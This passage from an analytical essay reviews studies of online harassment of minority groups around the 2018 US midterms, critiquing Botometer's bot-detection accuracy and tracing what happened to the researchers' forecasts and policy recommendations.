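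Flores-Saviaga and Savage showed that the pro-Trump forum The_Donald discussed Latinos and the election regularly while Reddit's Latino forums did not. BuzzFeed News reported that The_Donald's members had "drowned out Latino voices", but the researchers could not have shown this because they did not know which users were Latino.

### Hijacked flyers, hashtags and photographs

Immigration activists told the lab's researchers about a "know your rights" flyer that explained what to do if immigration officers stopped you. According to BuzzFeed News, somebody added false information to the flyer, and the altered version spread on social media. This is co-opting, which means taking over a group's hashtag, image or message and turning it against that group. Such a flyer is dangerous because people who trust the original could follow the false version and give up a legal right.

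Activists described several other versions of the tactic. Opponents filmed them and passed them off as immigration officers, or changed the meaning of images to make immigrant organisations seem to support white supremacists. In the study of Muslim Americans, a member of the Council on American-Islamic Relations (CAIR), a civil rights group, said "haters" had taken over the hashtag #CAIR and used it to harass Muslims. An organisation can do little about this because anyone can post under its hashtag.

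The immigration researchers wrote that hostile versions of a message drowned out the original in every case but one. A very similar project shows how this can happen. McAweeney, in *Online Manipulation of Visual Content for Anti-Immigrant Propaganda*, analysed about 943,000 tweets from one week of the crisis at the US-Mexico border for WITNESS, an organisation that helps activists use video. Twitter users can "quote" someone else's post, republishing it under their own comment. Somebody quoted a photograph meant to show solidarity with protest marches, using it to mock the marchers and warn of communism, and that version attracted more retweets than the original.

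McAweeney found five cases in which the hostile version overtook the original. In all five, the accounts that spread it had larger audiences than the person who first posted the image. A popular account can do this with a new caption, without bots or faked pictures. Pictures from anti-immigrant accounts were rarely treated this way, and 95 per cent of their most popular quote tweets agreed with the original message. The sample included 22,898 tweets with their own photographs or video, so the five cases show that activists can lose control of an image but not how often this happens.

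### Muslim Americans and Gab

Roya Pakzad and Niloufar Salehi wrote the study of Muslim Americans. Pakzad then worked with Woolley and Monaco on *Incubating Hate* (June 2019), a related study of Gab, the site where the Pittsburgh gunman had posted. They started with more than 10 million Gab posts from July to October 2018 and extracted 188,763 that contained at least one of 123 keywords. The keywords included slurs, the names of Muslim candidates, and general words such as "Muslim".

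Of the 12,590 users in this set, 27 per cent used a slur at least once, but only 18,531 posts, about 10 per cent, contained one. *Islamophobia and Gab*, a summary by the German Marshall Fund, the think tank that published the study, misreports the 27 per cent as a share of posts. A garbled sentence by Woolley and colleagues made this mistake easy to make. Their keyword table also wrongly lists 193,539 posts with a general keyword, which is more posts than the whole set contains.

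The 10 per cent figure probably greatly understates the hostility. Woolley and colleagues noticed that many posts without slurs still demonised Muslims, including one that described mosques as centres of weapons smuggling and human trafficking. But they did not code a sample of these posts, so the true share of hostile posts is unknown. The posts also had less to do with the midterms than one might assume from their dates, because only 3 per cent named a Muslim candidate.

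The title refers to the theory that hatred develops on fringe sites such as Gab and then moves to larger ones. Woolley and colleagues recommended watching Gab for early warnings of campaigns on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. Their data mostly show Gab users bringing in material from the larger platforms. Gab users linked to YouTube 13,751 times and to Twitter 10,206 times, far more than to any other site. The theory may be right, but the study didn't test it, because the team did not trace any post from Gab to a larger platform. Their most detailed example of a hoax that did spread from fringe sites to larger ones, a fake Starbucks coupon for African Americans, came from 4chan and Voat.

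One part of the study did find likely automation. A website called streetnews.one appeared in 2018 and published sensational stories about Muslims, some of them copied from other outlets. A single Gab user posted 659 of the 742 links to it on 16 days, often within seconds of each other. Woolley and colleagues thought that this user was very likely a bot, or a person using automation, and that the site might have been part of a campaign aimed at the election. The German Marshall Fund's summary calls the user a bot without qualification. Links to the site appeared in well under 1 per cent of the posts, and there is no evidence that many people followed them.

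In a later project, *Our Muslim Voices*, Pakzad and Salehi studied how Muslim Americans answer back, including by using hashtags such as #MuslimsReportStuff against stereotypes. The project won a research award from Facebook. The title of the resulting 2023 paper states its conclusion, that "sustained harm" limits what these efforts can achieve outside the community.

### Old stories and real people

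Joseff told BuzzFeed News that "age-old conspiracies or tropes" had come up in many of the case studies. The climate study found that old falsehoods were still driving arguments about climate science, and the abortion study found the same about Planned Parenthood. On Gab, people posting about Islam shared links to videos about George Soros and the New World Order, the same conspiracy theory that had produced many hits in the study of Jewish Americans. One video connected the theory to refugees.

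Fact-checkers had already rejected several of these stories, including the claim about fetal cells in food (by 2012) and the Sanger quotation (by 2015). Streetnews.one ran a false story about Muslim teenagers in Morocco nine months after a Moroccan news outlet had debunked it. Publishing a correction is evidently not enough to stop a story, although none of this work measured whether the people who shared these stories had seen the corrections.

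An old antisemitic conspiracy website also turned up in Kumleben's study of moderate Republicans. He collected tweets about the Republican Senate primary in Arizona and the funeral of the state's senator John McCain, who died three days before the vote. BuzzFeed News reported that bots were directing people in these conversations to the site. The site had published nothing new since 2017, so these may have been old bots that nobody had switched off rather than a campaign aimed at the midterms.

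BuzzFeed News gave no findings from the study of Black women who own guns. The lab had some reason to think they might be a target. Andscape's *Black female gun owners speak about Russian Facebook ads* describes the reaction to news that Russian ads during the 2016 election had used a picture of a Black woman firing a rifle, possibly to both encourage Black militancy and frighten white voters. However, this is evidence that the image of these women was used in 2016, not that they were attacked in 2018.

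Bots were rarely the main problem, although the Institute for the Future listed "bot-driven censorship" among the tactics found in the series. BuzzFeed News reported that bots were generally not a dominant presence in the Twitter conversations. Pakzad and Salehi found that people living in the United States spread a good deal of the anti-Muslim material, and the Jewish Americans in the ADL study also blamed people for the worst attacks. Direct comparisons between bots and people are scarce. Nonnecke's team coded only the bots' tweets, and Flores-Saviaga and Savage did not look for bots at all. The examples of co-opting, though, mostly required human judgement about which image or message to attack.

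Interviewees in several studies had little faith that the platforms would help them. The director of a CAIR chapter said there was too much abuse to keep muting and blocking the people who sent it. An immigration activist complained that Twitter had removed the account of a key organiser of a Black Lives Matter march in June 2018, which threw the march into disarray. McAweeney's interviewees thought the platforms' remedies ignored the people most affected by the abuse. These accounts explain why people distrusted the platforms, but they don't show how often the platforms failed to act on a complaint. By 2019, YouTube, for one, had closed the accounts behind four of the 28 videos that Gab users linked to most.

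## Did the measurements, the forecast and the recommendations hold up?

The bot counts have held up badly. Researchers who checked Botometer's results by hand found that many of the "bots" were people, and the tool no longer scores live accounts. The claims about harm and the forecast for 2020 were too vague to test properly. Few of the recommendations have made much progress in the United States, though European law now includes versions of several.

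### How many of the 861 bots were people?

A false positive is a human account that the tool marks as a bot. Even a modest rate of false positives matters when most accounts are human. In the study of Jewish Americans, Botometer scored 3,060 accounts and rated 861 as likely bots. Botometer's makers have assumed that 15 per cent of all Twitter accounts are bots. If the same share applied to this sample, 459 of the accounts were bots. Even if Botometer caught all 459, the other 402 accounts it flagged, or 47 per cent of those flagged, would have been people.

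Nobody knows the true share of bots in this sample, but it can be estimated from an error rate. This table assumes that Botometer catches 80 per cent of bots.

| Share of humans wrongly flagged | People among the 861 | Real bots among the 3,060 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 106 (12%) | 944 (31%) |
| 10% | 227 (26%) | 793 (26%) |
| 20% | 529 (61%) | 415 (14%) |
| 28.1% | 861 (100%) | 0 |

Error rates like these are realistic. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, reported tests of Botometer on accounts known to be run by humans, using the usual threshold of 0.5. In May 2019 it flagged 10.5 per cent of NASA-related accounts, 17.7 per cent of Reuters journalists and 35.9 per cent of staff at the German news agency dpa as bots. It had flagged 47 per cent of the members of Congress on Twitter in April 2018, before Woolley and Joseff's study,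 but only 0.4 per cent in May 2019, after it. Gallwitz and Kreil suspected that Botometer's makers had added the politicians to its training data in the meantime.

In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tested Botometer mostly on easy cases: American and German politicians, openly declared bots, and a labelled set from Botometer's makers. They collected daily scores for 4,134 accounts for three months in 2019, then resampled the data so that 15 per cent of the accounts were bots. At a threshold of 0.76, 41 per cent of the flagged accounts were human, and Botometer missed about 80 per cent of the bots. If 41 per cent of the 861 accounts were also human, that would be about 353 accounts. This is only a rough guide, because Woolley and Joseff used a lower threshold and Botometer did better on American politicians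 than on German ones.

Woolley and Joseff wrote that Botometer was more likely to miss bots than to flag people by mistake. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser found many errors of both kinds. These errors can offset each other in a count of bots, but not in a comparison of what bots and humans post, because each group then contains members of the other. The errors therefore weaken both the bot totals and the finding that humans used derogatory terms at a higher rate than bots.

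### The dispute over Botometer

Gallwitz and Kreil also argued that counting bots in this way is circular. A classifier that makes as few mistakes as possible should call an account with features *x* a bot when

p(Bot) · p(*x* | Bot) > (1 − p(Bot)) · p(*x* | Human)

Here p(Bot) is the share of bots in the population, and the other two terms are how often bots and humans have those features. The best threshold therefore depends on the share of bots, which is what researchers are trying to measure. They can produce almost any share they expect by moving the threshold. They could correct for this by checking a sample by hand, estimating the two error rates, and doing the arithmetic behind the table above, but few did.

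Gallwitz and Kreil did check accounts by hand, and Botometer did badly. It scored 51.8 per cent of 521,991 followers of German political parties above a threshold of 0.76. They examined 109 of these accounts and found no bots. They also obtained a list of 197,971 supposed bots from a study of tweets about vaccines. Of the 121 they could examine, 116 showed no sign of automation and were run by people, including doctors and public health researchers. The other five used some automation for harmless purposes, such as posting job advertisements.

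Their conclusion that they had "yet to see a single credible example of a malicious social bot" goes further than their evidence. They had to drop 11 deleted accounts from the vaccine sample, and any bots that Twitter had caught would be among them.

Many of the errors in the German sample came from accounts that were inactive or had tweeted only once. Neither could have entered Woolley and Joseff's sample, which required at least five tweets in 18 days and so selected for people who tweeted often. A study of tweets about mask-wearing, which Gallwitz and Kreil describe, is a closer parallel. Botometer flagged 29 of 500 randomly chosen accounts, but the researchers found no bots among the 500 and thought many were just people who tweeted a lot.

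In *Botometer 101* (2022), Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, members of the team behind Botometer, accused unnamed critics of choosing small sets of accounts with high error rates and using them to dismiss the whole field. They reported that the latest version separated bots from humans almost perfectly on its labelled training data, but admitted that it could do worse on unfamiliar accounts. Cherry-picking is a somewhat fair criticism of the tests on journalists or NASA staff, but it does not apply to the vaccine sample, which Gallwitz and Kreil took at regular intervals from the full list.

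The two sides disagree less about method. Yang and colleagues warned that a raw score of 0.7 does not mean a 70 per cent chance that an account is a bot. They advised researchers to check their threshold against hand-labelled accounts or, failing that, to try several. In their own demonstration, the choice of threshold reversed the result. Likely bots posted a larger share of the tweets about the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu than of those about Apple's shares when the threshold was 0.5, but a smaller share when it was 0.7. *Social Bots*, a guide published the following year, in 2023, still recommended hand-labelling accounts in the context being studied as the best solution.

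Yang and colleagues also recommended comparing the scores of accounts tweeting about a topic with those of a suitable baseline group. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser were wary of this too, because different groups of humans can have quite different scores.

Woolley and Joseff used a single threshold, had no baseline and reported no hand check. They also described their score as Botometer's "complete automation probability", which is separate from its ordinary score. The probability assumes that 15 per cent of accounts are bots, while the ordinary score in effect assumes about half, so if they did use the probability, their threshold was stricter than it looks. *Insights into elections*, another study of the 2018 midterms, used three detection tools, which at least reduces the dependence on one tool's mistakes.

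### Could anyone repeat the studies now?

Nobody could repeat the Twitter studies as the lab first did them. In February 2023 Twitter, which Elon Musk had bought and would later rename X, announced that it would end free access to its API, which outside software uses to collect data. Popular Science's *Twitter's latest bad idea will kill vital research and fun bot accounts* warned that this would damage research. Botometer had also relied on the API. Since June 2024 it has supplied archived scores based on data from before June 2023, according to *Botometer X Python API*, a notice from OSoMe, the Indiana University group that runs Botometer.

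A score from 2023 is poor evidence of what an account was doing in 2018. In Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's study, 27 per cent of the declared bots had scores both above and below 0.76 within three months. Scores from successive versions of the tool also aren't comparable. *Botometer V4*, an announcement from the Indiana research centre CNetS, says that the definition of the automation probability changed in version 4.

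Anyone who kept the 2018 tweets could partly solve this problem by scoring the accounts as they were then. Indiana University's *Botometer Pro Api* states that users can still calculate new scores from data they supply, and a simpler version of Botometer needs only the profile information that Twitter attached to each tweet. But Woolley and Joseff published hashtags and totals, not the tweets or a list of the accounts, so outsiders would need their files.

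A new study on the same scale would be slow or expensive. X charges researchers for each post they retrieve and limits pay-per-use customers to 3 million posts a month, so collecting 7.5 million tweets would take three months' allowance unless the researchers bought a larger contract.

European law may help, because the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give qualified researchers access to public data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the act's transparency rules, including those on data access. In July 2026 the Commission announced in *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* that X would give eligible researchers free access and stop forbidding them by contract to scrape public posts. X has until January 2027 to make these changes. An advisory board of national regulators thought the plan was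 insufficient, and the US government has announced that it will join Musk's challenge to the fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

The European rule covers research on risks in the EU. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* reports that platforms can't reject researchers because of their location, so an American team could apply. But the team would have to connect a study of the American midterms to a risk in the EU.

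Even with access, researchers may not get the right data. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, compared what users saw on Instagram and TikTok during two elections with what the platforms' research tools returned. Instagram's minimum follower count alone excluded 49 per cent of the posts that users had seen. Within weeks, about a fifth of the TikTok posts had become unavailable, often because they broke the rules, and the rate was roughly double for political posts. This would particularly affect a study of harassment, since platforms are most likely to remove the worst abuse.

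### Were the groups attacked more, and did they withdraw?

The Institute for the Future claimed that the groups in the series "were targeted at a disproportionally high level compared to other groups", but the lab had no outside group to compare them with. A fair test would count the abuse received by people inside and outside these groups. It would also allow for fame and how often each person posted, because prominent people who post a lot attract more abuse whatever their group.

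Investigators have made this kind of comparison when they had one propagandist's complete output. In 2019 the US Senate's intelligence committee reported that Russia's Internet Research Agency had targeted African Americans more than any other group around the 2016 election. The committee could make the comparison because the platforms had handed over the agency's posts and advertisements, which showed the audience for each. The lab had no comparable data for 2018.

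In a Pew Research Center survey from September 2020, 41 per cent of American adults said they had experienced online harassment. Among those who had, 54 per cent of Black and 47 per cent of Hispanic respondents thought their race or ethnicity was a reason, compared with 17 per cent of white respondents. These figures support the lab's view that minorities are attacked for who they are, but they do not show that minorities receive more abuse in total or that anyone organised it.

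Woolley and Joseff's claim about change over time is weaker. They wrote that antisemitic attacks were "rare and unexpected", even for prominent Jewish Americans, before Trump's election in November 2016. But the ADL's earlier study of journalists, which they cited, found thousands of antisemitic tweets from August 2015 to July 2016. They also wrote that people who belong to more than one minority, such as Jewish Latinas, are attacked more. That is plausible, but five interviews can't establish it.

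The Institute for the Future also claimed that the attacks "succeeded in damaging" the groups' political involvement. To show this, researchers would have to measure involvement before and after an attack, for example by counting political posts, public appearances or decisions to run for office, and compare the victims with similar people who had not been attacked. The series had only interviews, and even the five in the 2018 study gave mixed evidence.

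There is better evidence that harassment silences bystanders. In a 2017 Pew survey, 27 per cent of American adults said they had decided not to post something online after seeing others harassed. That is a large chilling effect, though the survey relied on people's own accounts and covered posts of every kind. The lab interviewed victims, so it would have missed most of these people.

### What happened in 2020

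The lab forecast that the targeting of social and issue groups would continue in 2020 and might get worse. It did continue, which was easy to predict. In August 2020, for example, two right-wing activists, Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman, arranged robocalls to thousands of people in Detroit, a mostly Black city. The recording warned that voting by mail would put their details into a database that police could use to find people with old warrants. This was targeted voter suppression, but the lab's methods would not have detected it because it came by telephone.

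Woolley also expected these groups to be the main targets, but that part of the forecast was less accurate. The Election Integrity Partnership, a group of American research organisations that monitored the 2020 campaign, found that the dominant false stories were about the election itself, especially claims of fraud. Prominent people with verified accounts, including Trump, did much to spread them. The stories were aimed at the general public, although some accused particular cities or communities of cheating. The lab did not repeat its measurements, so it is unknown whether attacks on the eight groups got worse.

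### What became of the recommendations

**Labels for bots.** Woolley and Joseff wanted companies to label highly automated accounts. Twitter introduced a label in 2022, but only for accounts whose owners chose to declare them automated. A California law in force since 2019 forbids using an undisclosed bot to deceive someone in order to influence a vote. Both measures depend largely on bot operators being honest, and propagandists have little reason to be. Compulsory labels based on detection software would catch more bots but, judging by Botometer's record, would also mislabel many human accounts.

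The two also wanted people to have finer control over who could see their tweets and send them notifications. Twitter made some progress in August 2020, when it let users limit who could reply to a post. In 2024 X reduced this control by letting blocked accounts see the public posts of the people who had blocked them.

One woman in the 2018 study did not know whom to contact at Instagram during the attack on her, and eventually turned to a friend in the company's fashion department. Woolley and Joseff wanted platforms to provide a proper chain of command for such emergencies. The EU's Digital Services Act partly meets this recommendation by requiring platforms to offer users a point of contact that isn't purely automated, but it sets no deadline for stopping an attack in progress. No federal law gives Americans the right to such a contact.

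**Benchmarks and fines.** Woolley and Joseff preferred benchmarks for the design of trending algorithms, advertising and bot policies, with penalties for companies that missed them, to Germany's approach of fining platforms for individual posts. This is probably their most successful idea, whether or not European legislators got it from them. The Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms assess and reduce the risks their systems create, and allows fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. However, the 2025 fine on X was for transparency failures, not harassment.

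**Section 230** of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects platforms from liability for most of what their users post. The Institute for the Future called for "modification" without specifying what should change. Members of both parties have proposed narrowing or repealing the law, but Congress had passed none of those proposals by the end of 2025. Repeal would have a limited effect on hate speech, because most hateful posts are legal and platforms would usually not be liable for them.

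The Institute for the Future's remaining legal proposal was to adapt "current First Amendment prohibitions on hate speech" to online platforms, but no such prohibitions exist. The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech, and in *Matal v. Tam* (2017), two years before the series came out, the Supreme Court confirmed that it protects speech that demeans people for their race or religion. Woolley and Joseff also cited an international treaty that requires countries to ban incitement to hatred, but the United States ratified it with a reservation rejecting any duty to restrict free speech.

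Some of what the interviewees suffered was already illegal. The First Amendment does not protect true threats, and the threats of sexual violence sent to one of the politicians could well be true threats. A more useful recommendation would have been for police and prosecutors to enforce existing laws on threats and stalking more often.

### Woolley's later view

In his 2023 book, *Manufacturing Consensus*, Woolley put less weight on bots as a way to persuade voters directly. He argued that bot makers were often trying to reach the public by influencing trending algorithms and journalists. He also wrote about campaigns that recruited ordinary people with small online followings to post on their behalf, whom bot detectors would miss because they are real people.

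Before the 2024 election, Woolley and colleagues at the University of Texas interviewed political consultants and technology vendors about generative AI. The interviewees expected it to speed up the writing and targeting of messages. If they were right, generative AI undermines the assumption in much of the earlier work that mass-produced propaganda is repetitive. A program that can write a different message for every recipient leaves researchers far fewer copied phrases to find.
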